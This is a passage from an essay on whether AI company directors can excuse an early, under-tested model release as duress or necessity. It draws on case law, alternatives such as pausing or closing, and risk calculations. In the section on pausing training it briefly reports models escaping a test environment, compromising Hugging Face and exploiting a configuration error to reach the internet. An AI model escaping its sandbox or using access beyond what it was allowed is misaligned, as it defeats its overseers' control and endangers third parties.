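The same difficulty arises in contract law, because most businesses sign contracts under some pressure. In English law, a company that wants to undo a contract for economic duress must show that the other side applied illegitimate pressure, that the pressure caused it to sign, and that it had no reasonable alternative. Usually, the other side has threatened to break an existing contract unless it gets more money, so the pressure from the investor who goes back on its promise could count as illegitimate.

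An investor that withholds money would be in a weaker legal position if it had first misled the firm. In a shipping case, the owners of the *Cenk Kaptanoglu* broke a contract to carry scrap metal to China by hiring the ship out to someone else. They promised the customer another ship and full compensation, so the customer did not look for a replacement. When time was short, they offered the replacement only if the customer gave up its claims. Arbitrators found duress, and a judge upheld their decision. An investor would be behaving in much the same way if it kept saying the money was on its way, then added its condition once the firm had stopped looking elsewhere.

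Lawful pressure rarely counts as a threat. The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021). Times Travel, a Birmingham travel agent, sold almost nothing but tickets for the airline, which ran the only direct flights between Britain and Pakistan. Several agents said the airline owed them commission. In September 2012 the airline gave notice to end Times Travel's contract and cut its fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60, as it was entitled to do. This would soon have put Times Travel out of business. A week after the cut, Times Travel signed a new contract that gave up its claims for past commission. The airline had refused to let a Times Travel director take the draft away to get legal advice.

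Everyone accepted that the pressure had caused Times Travel to sign and that it had no reasonable alternative. Times Travel still lost because all five judges held that the pressure was legitimate. Lord Hodge, for the majority, said that English law has no general duty of good faith in contracting and no general remedy for unequal bargaining power. He found only two situations in which English courts had recognised duress by lawful acts. In one, a person exploits knowledge of a crime by the victim or a close relative of the victim. In the other, a person facing a legal claim uses reprehensible means to manoeuvre the claimant into dropping it. He thought the airline had merely driven a hard bargain as a monopolist.

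Lord Burrows would have treated slightly more demands as illegitimate. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, he thought a demand illegitimate if the party making it had deliberately made the other party more vulnerable and did not genuinely believe in its own legal position. The airline's demand was not illegitimate under this test because the airline sincerely, though mostly wrongly, believed that it did not owe the commission.

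Two older cases that the judges discussed are closer to an investor withholding money. The cigarette distributor Gallaher wrongly believed that a customer owed it £17,000 for stolen stock, and threatened to withdraw the customer's credit, which it was entitled to do at any time. The customer paid and could not recover the money on the ground of duress. In Australia, a bank helped a company in serious financial difficulty after the company's directors personally guaranteed its debts and mortgaged their own property. The court enforced the guarantees and mortgages.

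In England, then, a new investor, an existing investor and a lender could almost certainly all insist on their terms. American law may protect a firm slightly more, because an influential summary of it treats a threat as improper if making the threat breaches a duty of good faith under an existing contract. That might help a firm against its lender, but not against an investor with whom it has no contract yet.

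A successful claim would cancel the agreement, freeing the firm from its promise to release early. That would give directors a reason to refuse an early release, but it would not excuse directors who went ahead with one. The firm can also lose the claim if it stands by the agreement once the pressure has ended, for instance by keeping the investor's money and leaving the model on sale.

Chapman (2012), in *Canadian Contractual Duress and Criminal Duress*, observes that duress has expanded greatly in contract law, while the criminal defence has narrowed until it hardly ever succeeds. Chapman finds the current law illogical, but there is a good reason for some difference. Undoing a contract takes a benefit away from the party that applied the pressure, whereas a criminal defence excuses harm to someone who applied none.

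### Did OpenAI's investors threaten it?

If OpenAI did not restructure, its 2024 investors could reportedly ask for their money back, and the later round led by SoftBank could shrink. These proposals were offers rather than threats on both baselines, because when OpenAI negotiated the deals, it had no right to the money and no evident reason to expect it on easier terms.

The repayment condition looks more like a threat once OpenAI had the money, because repaying billions of dollars would have left it worse off than before the request. But OpenAI had agreed to the condition, so investors who used it would have been doing what the contract allowed and what OpenAI had reason to expect, unlike a lender who leaves a loan alone for years and then adds a new demand. The same is true of the smaller sum from SoftBank's round.

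On Zimmerman's test, OpenAI would have to show that these investors had kept it from getting better terms elsewhere, and nothing in the reported conditions suggests this. Feinberg's view is more favourable to OpenAI, but OpenAI would still have to say that doing without the money was unacceptable. OpenAI instead argued that it needed the money to stay among the leading developers.

### Does it matter whether there was a threat?

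If the investor made no threat, the directors cannot plead duress but could still plead necessity, which covers pressure from any source. Zimmerman concedes that a man washed ashore by a storm is as unable to look for a better job as a man kidnapped by the factory owner. Likewise, a firm with an empty bank account cannot pay its staff, whether its investor broke a promise or never made one. The directors' choice is equally hard either way, and they would have to pass the same tests of imminence, alternatives and proportion.

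An investor still differs from a storm because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the weather stays the same whatever conduct we excuse. An investor who expects firms to refuse dangerous terms has a reason to propose safer ones, so directors should not treat the first terms as fixed.

Whether the investor made a threat matters more for judging the investor than for judging the firm's directors. An investor that broke its contract to force an early release wronged the firm, and the directors can fairly complain. But if an investor only made an offer, knowing that the tests mattered and paying the firm to skip them, the public may still blame it for encouraging the firm to endanger people. That need not make the directors any less to blame, because two people can each be fully to blame for the same wrong.

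### Harm to people outside the contract

A court that cancels a contract can order each side to return what it received, but it cannot undo an injury to someone who used an unsafe model. The injured person may also struggle to recover anything from the investor.

The old English authority on duress is *Gilbert v Stone* (1647). Twelve armed men threatened to kill Stone unless he took Gilbert's horse. The judge still held Stone liable, because Gilbert could not claim against the men who made the threat and would otherwise get nothing. Edelman and Dyer (2014), in *A defence of duress in the law of torts?*, doubt that this should still be the rule. They argue that Gilbert could probably now sue the armed men for causing him loss by unlawful means, though they offer their conclusions tentatively. In 1868, the Supreme Court of Tennessee did accept duress as a defence for a man who had scattered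 another man's cotton on the orders of Confederate soldiers.

The claim Gilbert could bring today would rarely work against an investor. It requires that the armed men acted unlawfully towards Stone and intended to cause Gilbert loss. An investor who declines to invest, or a lender who calls in a debt, does nothing unlawful. An investor who breaks a promise to pay might be acting unlawfully, but presumably intends a profitable launch, not harm to users. If the investor's pressure also excused the firm from liability, the victims could have nobody to sue, which was the judge's concern in 1647.

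As a compromise, Edelman and Dyer suggest that the law might permit a person under duress to act but still make them pay for any loss they cause. This would be fairer to the public than a complete defence, provided the firm had enough money left to pay.

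## What else could the company do?

The defenses of necessity and duress both fail if the person had a reasonable alternative. The example firm's directors therefore have to rule out every other lawful course, while a critic needs to find only one they could reasonably have taken. The directors had at least six options: delaying this release, pausing training, selling a narrower product, raising less money on other terms, merging or selling the company, and closing it. The law generally permits all six, and they differ mainly in how large the losses are and who bears them.

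### Delaying one release

Suppose the firm has $30 million, spends $5 million a month and needs two more months to finish its tests. It can turn the investor down, finish the tests and still have $20 million and a tested model to sell or show to other investors. The shareholders would bear most of the cost, and some users would get a useful product later. If the delay broke a contract with a customer, the firm would probably owe damages, which makes waiting more expensive but rarely impossible. For a firm with six months of cash, waiting looks reasonable unless nobody would buy the tested model or fund the firm afterwards.

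Large developers have delayed releases too. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported on 7 August 2026 that OpenAI was holding back its newest model. The model was on sale within five weeks, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). By then people were using Astra so heavily that OpenAI had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 Pro plan to save computing power. A few weeks' delay evidently did not drive customers away, though a year's delay might have.

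### Pausing training

Pausing training usually delays later models as well as the next one, and expensive computers may stand idle. But it can also save money for a firm that is short of cash. If training accounts for $2 million of the $5 million the example firm spends each month, stopping it would make $30 million last ten months instead of six. The saving would be smaller if a long contract required the firm to pay for computing power it didn't use.

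OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. In July, its models broke out of a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It reviewed the work piece by piece before restarting it, and gave priority to safety research. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks as part of the same effort.

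OpenAI did this while its main rival carried on. Anthropic had said a few days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them a strong reason to look fast.

In a second, broader pause, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of its research models used a configuration error in September to get limited internet access. It had resumed training by 24 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

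Continuing would also have hurt OpenAI. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of the company's researchers would have left without the August pause. Its heads of ethics and safety systems had already left. But Freedman also said that how long such efforts lasted would depend partly on market pressure. The two pauses show that a rich developer can stop some of its most important work for days or weeks while others continue, but not that it could stop for a year, or that a start-up could afford to do the same.

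### Selling less or raising less

A company can also release only what it has tested, or limit the release to selected customers. Anthropic did something similar in June 2026 with a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for cybersecurity. Anthropic's head of product management told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative". The example firm had finished two-thirds of its tests, so it could perhaps sell a tool that summarises documents and leave out the part that runs code. It would earn less and offer its customers less. This works only if the firm can separate the safe functions from the others, which may be difficult if users can get the same model to do things the product was not meant to do.

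Raising less money mainly hurts the people who own the firm. Suppose the investor had offered $60 million for a fifth of the shares, valuing the firm at $300 million. Another fund offers only $20 million for a quarter, valuing it at $80 million, but sets no deadline for releasing the model. If the company took the second offer, the founders would own a smaller part of a less valuable company, and earlier investors might have to approve the deal. The loss would be painful, but the founders and investors accepted the risk of losses in the hope of profit.

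Sometimes no such fund exists. In 2025 the chatbot company Character.AI was considering a sale, and its executives were also seeking several hundred million dollars from investors at a valuation of over $1 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. The company was bankrupt by the following October. Directors who can list the investors who turned them down have a better excuse than directors who spoke to only one.

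### Merging with a rival

OpenAI's 2018 Charter commits the company to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project shares OpenAI's values, cares about safety and comes close to building AGI first. The Charter suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed within two years.

Investors knew about this promise, because the agreements they signed in 2019 put the Charter first. *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that same year that its "goal isn't to be the ones to build it". After saying this, OpenAI can hardly claim that it is unreasonable to expect it to give up its place in the race.

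But the promise applies only if OpenAI agrees that the other project shares its values, so a company that thinks all its rivals are careless would never have to act on such a clause. The example firm could be less selective and join any developer willing to finish the tests. Its founders would lose control and some staff would lose their jobs. Competition authorities might object to a merger between two of the largest developers, but would have less reason to object if one of them bought a start-up about to fail.

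### What happened to Character.AI

Character.AI, whose chatbots imitate fictional characters and celebrities, is an example of a company that put off a sale until it was bankrupt. Families had sued the company, claiming that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using its service, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Koebler (2026) reported in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company had made its product worse and was still losing a lot of cash.

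On 12 October 2026 the company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, an American procedure that let it keep operating under court supervision while it looked for a buyer. It told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that its board had reviewed the alternatives and that it would wind the platform down if nobody made a suitable bid. Meanwhile the chatbots stayed online, subscriptions continued and users could export or delete their data.

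The auction ended in early December. A company called Smirks and Pangs won the platform, including the AI models, with a bid worth over $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. The two deals total about a twentieth of the $1 billion valuation executives had been discussing a year earlier. The court was due to consider both on 7 and 8 December.

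The users had little say in the sale. It covered 21 million accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The buyer was an investment vehicle formed only in November, Faisal (2026) reported in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*. Thirty-nine states and Washington, D.C., had asked for nine conditions to protect users' data. The company's draft sale contract included none of them, Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*.

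The contract the buyer signed in November, before the auction raised the price, required a court order allowing users' chats to move without anyone's further consent. The court also had to find that the buyer was not liable for anything that had happened between users and the chatbots before the sale. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Character.AI's own promises about privacy and age checks would lapse when the deal closed, and that the buyer made no promises about how it would handle privacy or safety afterwards. After the auction, Character.AI said that the buyer was committed to high safety standards and would not receive the accounts of anyone under 18.

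An AI company can therefore fail in a fairly orderly way, with most of the financial loss falling on its owners and creditors. But failure does not necessarily take a risky product off the market, and people with claims about past conversations may have to pursue what is left of the old company. Directors who worry about where their model will end up have a reason to look for a buyer early, while they can still insist on safety conditions. Once the company is in bankruptcy, the pressure is to get the best price for the creditors.

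### Closing the company

If nobody suitable wants to buy the example firm, it can close. The staff would lose their jobs, the investors would lose their money and customers would have to find another supplier. Creditors might not be paid in full, especially if the directors waited until the last week, so closing early is usually better for them. The firm could keep the untested model out of any sale, though a bankruptcy court might resist if the model was the only asset worth selling.

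A solvent company can almost always choose to close, so its directors can rarely say truthfully that they had no alternative, only that closing was too much to ask. Whether it was depends on how staying open would affect the public. It is sometimes reasonable to pay taxes late to keep a business open when it would be unreasonable to endanger lives for the same purpose. Other companies have accepted heavy losses to leave a bad situation, as Lafarge's competitors did in Syria.

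### Do directors owe shareholders a launch?

Directors might reply that these options would cost shareholders money, which the law obliges them to protect. Many American companies, including the largest AI developers, are registered in Delaware. Akin Gump's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013) explains that directors of an ordinary Delaware company have traditionally had a duty to maximise the value of its shares. But under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors who had no conflict of interest acted in good faith and on adequate information. A judge will not normally overturn their decision just because a better one was available. The rule protects decisions such as postponing a launch because an unsafe model could bring lawsuits and ruin the firm's reputation.

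Directors of a public benefit corporation have even more freedom, because they must balance other interests against the shareholders'. Under section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, they satisfy their duties if their decision about that balance is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest.

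This protects bold directors as well as cautious ones. Under the same section, directors owe no duty under these provisions to the people the company affects, so a member of the public could not use it to stop the example firm's release. The directors would have to show that they were informed. That may be awkward after cutting the tests short, but they had read a memo on what was missing, and a court might accept that. Because the law leaves the decision to the directors, it is hard for them to claim that they were legally required to release. They may not knowingly break the law to make a profit, so if a statute required the tests, they could not use their duty to shareholders as an excuse at all.

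Directors' duties change less near insolvency than people often suppose, and neither near-insolvency nor insolvency creates a duty to gamble on a launch. In *Gheewalla* (2007), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors of a company that is close to insolvency but still solvent must keep serving the company for the benefit of its shareholders. Once the company is insolvent, creditors can sue the directors on its behalf for breaching their duties.

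The gamble can nonetheless tempt shareholders. Suppose the example firm owes $20 million and has assets worth $20 million, so its shares are worth nothing. A hasty launch has a one-in-four chance of making the firm worth $80 million and will otherwise leave it with nothing. The launch keeps the firm's expected value at $20 million, but it raises the expected value of the shares from zero to $15 million and cuts the creditors' expected repayment from $20 million to $5 million. When directors say the company's finances forced them to launch, they may only mean that its owners had little left to lose. The public is in a worse position than the creditors, who at least agreed to lend.

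### Could shareholders force a release?

Investors would find it very hard to use the courts to force the company to release a model before testing it. Under section 367 of the Delaware Code, shareholders can sue to enforce a public benefit corporation's balancing duty only if they together own at least 2% of its shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less. In a listed company worth $500 billion, that is only 0.0004% of the shares, so plenty of investors could sue. But they would still have to show that the board was uninformed or conflicted, or that no sensible person would have waited for the tests. Even if they won, a judge would be unlikely to order the company to release an untested model.

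Shareholders have more power when they vote. If the investor and its allies hold enough shares in the example firm, they can replace the board with people who will launch the model. This threatens the directors' jobs, but it does not force them to endanger anyone. They can refuse to launch the model and be voted out, leaving the decision to their successors. Ordinary investors in OpenAI lack this power because the non-profit foundation appoints the board.

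The only remaining pressure is the investor's power to withhold its money, which is what the directors started with. They cannot make that pressure stronger by calling it a legal duty.

### Would stopping only help less careful rivals?

Companies often object that these alternatives would do no good. They argue that if a careful developer stops alone, careless ones will take the lead, and that if it sells, somebody else will run the model. Anthropic relied on the first argument when it withdrew its commitment to pause.

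Like the argument in *Flick*, this objection may help justify continuing, but it does not show that the directors were unable to stop. Someone who buys a stolen bicycle because another customer would have bought it anyway has not been forced to buy it. Futility is still relevant to excuses, since it is harder to blame people for refusing to ruin themselves for nothing. But this applies only if the sacrifice would achieve nothing, which depends on how easily others would replace the company.

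A company that calls stopping futile because "someone else would do it" has to show how dangerous its rivals' models would be, as well as how much of its business they would replace. As a rough calculation, suppose the expected harm from its release is 10 on some scale. If it holds the model back, rivals provide a fraction *r* of what it would have provided, using models that are *h* times as dangerous. The harm is then 10 × *r* × *h*, so stopping makes matters worse only if *r* × *h* is greater than 1. If rivals would replace 90% of the example firm's business with models half as dangerous, because they had finished their tests, stopping would cut the harm from 10 to 4.5. If their models were twice as dangerous, the harm would rise to 18.

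The calculation leaves out the effect on the race, which matters most for the leading developers. The firm in the example has no lead for a rival to take over. When a leading developer stops, its rivals may feel less pressure to hurry and can no longer build on its newest work, but the world may also lose that developer's safety research. Anthropic's argument works best if other companies could easily replace it as a builder of powerful models but not as a source of safety research. This is possible, since some safety research needs access to the most advanced models. But some of Anthropic's researchers could continue their work elsewhere, so the company should have to give evidence that its safety research would be harder to replace than its models.

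Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) accepts that pausing alone can sometimes be worthwhile. In the version that took effect in February, the company promised to delay a highly capable model as needed to contain catastrophic risk if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one. If there was strong evidence that all competitors with such models had contained the risk, it promised to delay until it matched their safety. When the danger from rivals is a major reason for going ahead, the risk report must compare Anthropic with those rivals, and both the board and a separate body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it. These are useful safeguards against relying on the argument too easily, but they don't commit the company to any delay in what may be the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless.

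OpenAI's two short pauses are a small test of the argument. OpenAI stopped some of its work in August while Anthropic continued, and there is little sign that OpenAI lost its place among the leaders. The next month, according to Siddiqui, Altman talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. So one company's pause may make a joint pause easier to propose, though rivals may not agree to it. The evidence is too limited to settle what would happen if a leading developer stopped for a year.

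The worry about selling is better supported, since Character.AI's models are due to pass to a new owner who made few promises in the contract. But that is a reason to choose the buyer carefully or to close instead, not to release early. The worry about rivals doesn't justify an early release either. Even if it meant that the example firm should neither leave the market nor sell its model, it would not rule out spending two months and $10 million of the firm's own money to finish the tests.

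## Can saving a company be proportionate to a catastrophic risk?

Even if every alternative to an early release would have closed the example firm, its directors would still have to show that saving it was proportionate to the danger. A release is justified only if the harm it prevents outweighs the harm it does. An excuse requires only that the release was not grossly out of proportion to the pressure. When a release adds even a tiny chance of killing everyone, saving a company will rarely meet either standard, unless the company's survival itself protects the public.

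### Two standards of proportion

Suppose a gunman threatens to break a taxi driver's hand unless the driver rams an empty shop. The driver obeys and causes $200,000 of damage. We might excuse him even if we think the damage is worse than a broken hand, and therefore that he did not choose the lesser evil. But hardly anyone would excuse him for driving into a crowd to save his hand.

The *Swiss Criminal Code* (1937) puts the two standards in neighbouring articles. Under article 17, a person who commits an offence to avert an immediate danger acts lawfully if this protects "interests of higher value". Article 18 instead reduces the penalty if the person could reasonably have been expected to give up whatever was in danger, and imposes no penalty otherwise.

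Article 18 covers danger to property, whereas section 35 of the German code excuses only people who face a danger to life, limb or liberty. *Tracing the Permission to Act in Necessity in the Germanic Tradition* (Messner-Kreuzbauer, 2024) sets out principles common to German, Austrian and Swiss law that help explain the German limit. Under these principles, anyone who kills, severely injures or endangers innocent bystanders does wrong, even to save a life. The law can at most excuse them, if the situation was so pressing that it understandably limited their freedom of choice. Fear of death can limit almost anyone's freedom of choice in this way, but fear of losing property seldom does.

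German law treats danger to property mainly as a possible justification. In one case, a crew lawfully destroyed sea cables to save their ship. But an owner has to bear the loss if their property is worth less than what they would damage to save it.

The Swiss rule would therefore let the example firm's directors plead the loss of their business, but the defence would probably fail, because the founders and investors, who had gambled on the firm, could reasonably be expected to give it up rather than put strangers in serious danger.

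### Killing to stay alive

English law does not excuse killing an innocent person, even to save one's own life. The classic case is *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens*, which the High Court of England and Wales decided in 1884. The crew of a yacht had escaped from a storm in an open boat and were close to death from hunger and thirst. Thomas Dudley and Edwin Stephens killed the ship's boy, Richard Parker, and fed on his body until a ship rescued them. The jury found that they would probably have died otherwise, and that Parker was likely to have died first.

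The court still found the sailors guilty of murder. Lord Coleridge pointed out that a ship might have come the next day, or never, and that the killing would have been useless in either case. He asked, "Who is to be the judge of this sort of necessity?" If necessity were a defence, the person who stood to gain would decide whether someone else had to die, as the sailors did when they picked the weakest and youngest person in the boat.

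Coleridge admitted that judges must sometimes set standards they could not reach themselves, and left any mercy to the Crown. His reasoning is a better response to a plea of justification than to a plea of excuse, because it does not explain why the two men deserved blame for giving in to a temptation he might not have resisted. German law could have excused them because they were in danger of death.

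A century later, the House of Lords held in *Regina Respondent and Howe Appellant* (1987) that duress is no defence to murder, either for the killer or for someone who helps at the scene. Lord Hailsham reasoned that an innocent person's life is at least as valuable as one's own, so someone who kills under a threat cannot claim to have chosen the lesser evil. Lord Mackay thought it repugnant for the law to let anyone choose which innocent person should die.

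Hailsham's argument seems to confuse the two standards, because an excuse does not require choosing the lesser evil. A better reason for the rule is that we may expect people to die rather than deliberately kill someone who has done nothing to them. Some people will find that too demanding, but expecting directors to accept bankruptcy is much less demanding.

Neither ruling strictly covers the directors, because they do not intend to kill anyone. Drivers impose a small risk of death on others, often just to save time, so it cannot always be wrong to weigh money or convenience against a risk to life. Whether the example firm's survival could be worth the risk depends partly on the size of the risk and on who would bear the losses if things went wrong.

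### The ship and the dock

A company looking for a precedent would find a better one in the Supreme Court of Minnesota's *Vincent et al. v. Lake Erie Transp. Co* (1910). In November 1905, the steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at a dock in Duluth when an exceptionally violent storm began. No tug would come to tow it away, and sailing would have been reckless. The crew kept the ship tied to the dock, replacing each rope as it wore through, while the waves threw the ship against the dock. The ship survived but did $500 of damage to the dock.

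The court found that the crew had shown good judgment and prudent seamanship, but it still made the shipowner pay for the damage because the crew had deliberately "preserved the ship at the expense of the dock". The judges compared the shipowner to a starving man, who may take food without guilt but should pay for it once he can. Two judges dissented because they saw the damage as an accident of the storm for which nobody was at fault.

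Christie (2006), in *The Unwarranted Conclusions Drawn From Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co*, warns against relying too heavily on the case. The case set one party's property against another's, and nothing suggests that the crew's lives were in danger. Christie denies that anyone has a general right to destroy other people's property to save their own. He accepts that people may destroy property to save lives, and argues that they owe nothing for it if they did not cause the danger. In an English case about a stranded tanker that discharged oil to avoid breaking up, the trial judge, Devlin, said that keeping people alive "belongs to a different scale of values" from protecting property. The example firm's directors instead want to risk lives to save property.

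The *Vincent* rule seems fair because, once the shipowner paid, the dock owners were roughly where they had been before the storm, and the shipowner still had a ship. The philosophers Joel Feinberg and Jules Coleman, whom Christie criticises, explain such cases by distinguishing between infringing a right and violating it. In their view, someone who takes what they need in an emergency infringes the owner's right, but violates it only if they do not pay afterwards.

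On this view, a company may save itself at other people's expense only if it can compensate them for the damage. It cannot compensate people who die, although it can pay their families, and it cannot fully compensate victims if the damage exceeds everything it owns. If the example firm had $20 million left and its model did $2 billion of damage, the victims would get at most a cent for each dollar they lost. The firm could buy insurance before the release, and an insurer's refusal to cover the risk would give the directors some evidence that it is large. But no policy could compensate the public for a catastrophe that left nobody alive to make a claim.

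Keeping a model on sale also resembles keeping the ship roped to the dock. The court stressed that the crew held the ship there by their own efforts, and the directors would likewise choose each day to leave the model available. Even if the first week's damage surprised them, later damage would not.

### A calculation with invented figures

Suppose an AI company worth $500 billion will fail unless it releases a model early, and the early release adds a one-in-100,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth. The expected death toll is 80,000 (8 billion divided by 100,000), although the release would almost certainly kill nobody.

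American officials put a dollar value on small risks of death when they decide, for example, whether a road improvement is worth its cost. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently values each death prevented at $14.2 million in analyses with a 2025 base year. At that price, 80,000 deaths come to about $1.14 trillion, more than twice what the company is worth. The release would break even at an added risk of about one in 227,000.

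The same sum can be read as a price for each person's consent. At $14.2 million a life, a one-in-100,000 risk of death comes to $142 per person. Even if everyone would accept the risk for that amount, the company could not afford to pay it to all 8 billion people.

If the example firm, which its investor valued at $300 million, added the same risk, the expected harm would be about 3,800 times the firm's value. A small firm's model would probably add less risk, but the imbalance is large enough to matter for an excuse too. We may excuse the taxi driver for doing somewhat more harm than he avoided, but not for doing thousands of times more.

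The price of a life is open to dispute. People in poorer countries can pay less to avoid a risk, so a worldwide average would be lower. But it seems wrong for a company's risk to become more acceptable because the people it endangers are poor. The calculation also places no value on future generations. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses a similar method to estimate how much society should pay for safety. Avoiding a 1% risk of death would be worth about $100,000 a person, more than average annual output per person. Spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing the risk is worthwhile in most of the cases Jones models, even if future generations are given no value.

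Other economic models give much higher limits on acceptable risk because they include the benefits of AI to everyone. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) analyzes when a benevolent planner would develop transformative AI that raised economic growth to 30% a year. If the risk of extinction arose only once, at the outset, the planner would go ahead only if it were below 0.28%. This limit is over 600 times the break-even risk for the $500 billion company, but the planner weighs extinction against the extra growth, while the company weighs it against its own survival. The company could count the growth too if it would not happen otherwise. If an early release only brings the benefits forward by two months, the company can count only two months of them.

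### What the calculation leaves out

A $2 trillion company would pass the test that the $500 billion company failed, because its value exceeds $1.14 trillion. It would be strange if becoming more valuable gave a company permission to endanger everyone. The mistake is to assume that a company's whole market value would disappear if it failed.

Insolvency moves much of that value to other people. Data centres keep working under a new owner, engineers find other jobs and customers buy from rivals. After Character.AI went bankrupt, its chatbots stayed online while it looked for a buyer. Some things are lost, such as teams that worked well together, months when people and machines stand idle, lawyers' fees and technology that nobody else knows how to run. Employees may also struggle before they find work.

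Suppose that when the $500 billion company fails, buyers pay $300 billion for its assets, and rivals gain $120 billion from its former staff and customers. Investors lose a great deal, but society as a whole loses $80 billion. The break-even risk falls to about one in 1.4 million. If the $2 trillion company lost the same proportion of its value, society would lose $320 billion, and its release would also fail the test.

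Limited liability can also make a launch look very safe to investors when it looks reckless to the public. Shareholders in the $500 billion company can lose at most $500 billion, so a one-in-100,000 chance of losing it all gives them an expected loss of $5 million, leaving aside the danger to their own lives. The public's expected loss is $1.14 trillion.

The *Vincent* rule works against this. *R. C. Vincent and Another v. Lake Erie Transportation Company*, a case summary with an economic analysis, argues that it was efficient for the shipowner to pay for the damage because the crew were better placed than the dock owners to weigh the ship against the dock. A shipowner who expects to pay will sacrifice the dock only when the ship is worth more, but a company that cannot pay for the damage it causes has no such reason to be careful.

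Even an accurate total would not show whether the release was fair. A patient may reasonably accept a one-in-100,000 risk of death from an operation that will relieve their own pain. When a release saves a company, the investors and staff get most of the benefit, but people who have never heard of the company share the risk. If the release saves investors $2 billion and imposes an expected harm of $1 billion on strangers, the benefit exceeds the expected harm, but the strangers can still ask why they should bear that harm.

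### How likely is a catastrophe?

The whole calculation depends on the one-in-100,000 figure, and experts' estimates of the risk from AI differ by far more than any plausible correction to the other numbers. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to work out the odds. Some people use "doom" to mean human extinction, while others include lesser disasters.

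In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The audience at the event in the paper's title, a discussion of the subject at Harvard, gave a mean of 50.5% beforehand, but they had chosen to attend.

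Individual estimates vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Amodei at 10–25%, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20% and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. It adds that such figures are hard to compare because many experts give no timeframe. The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks the probability is effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). That survey also found that many AI experts knew little about basic AI safety ideas, which may explain some of the disagreement.

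Recent estimates still differ. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that "we all die" because of AI smarter than humans at about 50%. The economist Joshua Gans is more hopeful, as the title of his reply to Jones's argument suggests (*i think we will be ok*).

These are estimates for AI as a whole, and the directors need to know how much one early release adds. Suppose, again inventing the figure, that it accounts for one five-thousandth of the total risk, and that the total is a risk of everyone dying:

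| Total risk from AI | Risk added by the release | Expected deaths | Price at $14.2 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 in 50 million | 160 | $2.3 billion |
| 5% | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | $1.14 trillion |
| 50% | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | $11.4 trillion |

On the lowest estimate, the expected harm is far less than the $80 billion society would lose if the large company failed. Someone who agrees with LeCun could therefore think the release proportionate, while someone who agrees with Irving would think it outrageous.

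Directors who need the money have a reason to prefer the lowest estimate of the risk. Coleridge saw the same problem in letting people judge their own necessity. It would be fairer for someone with no stake in the company to estimate the risk before the release and publish the reasoning. The example firm's directors can hardly rely on uncertainty that their own tests could have reduced.

### Could saving the company protect the public?

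A careful developer may reply that its survival protects the public, because it does safety research, builds defences against other people's AI and shows rivals that they can afford to be cautious. If it closed, the public might be in more danger. This is a claim of justification. It resembles the argument against pausing alone, except that the threat to the company's safety work is bankruptcy rather than falling behind.

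The reply could be right, because a small reduction in a very large risk is worth a lot. The figures in *The Economics of p(doom)* imply that a benevolent planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to remove the risk, even if it were as low as LeCun's estimates suggest. Safety work could therefore be worth far more to the public than the company's market value.

The company would still have to compare the protection its survival would give the public with the danger of the release. Suppose an early release adds a one-in-100,000 chance of catastrophe and raises the company's chance of survival from 40% to 90%. The release would make the public safer only if the company's survival reduced the risk of catastrophe by more than one in 50,000, because the release raises the chance of survival by only 50 percentage points.

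To support such a claim, the company would need evidence that its safety work reduces danger outside its own products. It could point to rivals that have adopted its methods, or to serious flaws it found in their models. As with a pause by one company alone, it would also need to show that its researchers could not continue this work elsewhere. And it would have to subtract from the benefit any danger its survival creates, such as the pressure its next model puts on rivals to hurry.

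The example firm would have trouble with all of this. It is small, and nothing suggests that other developers depend on its safety research. It also wants to survive by skipping a third of its own tests, which is a poor sign of how it would behave afterwards. A leading developer with a long record of published safety research would have a better case, though it is less likely to face bankruptcy.

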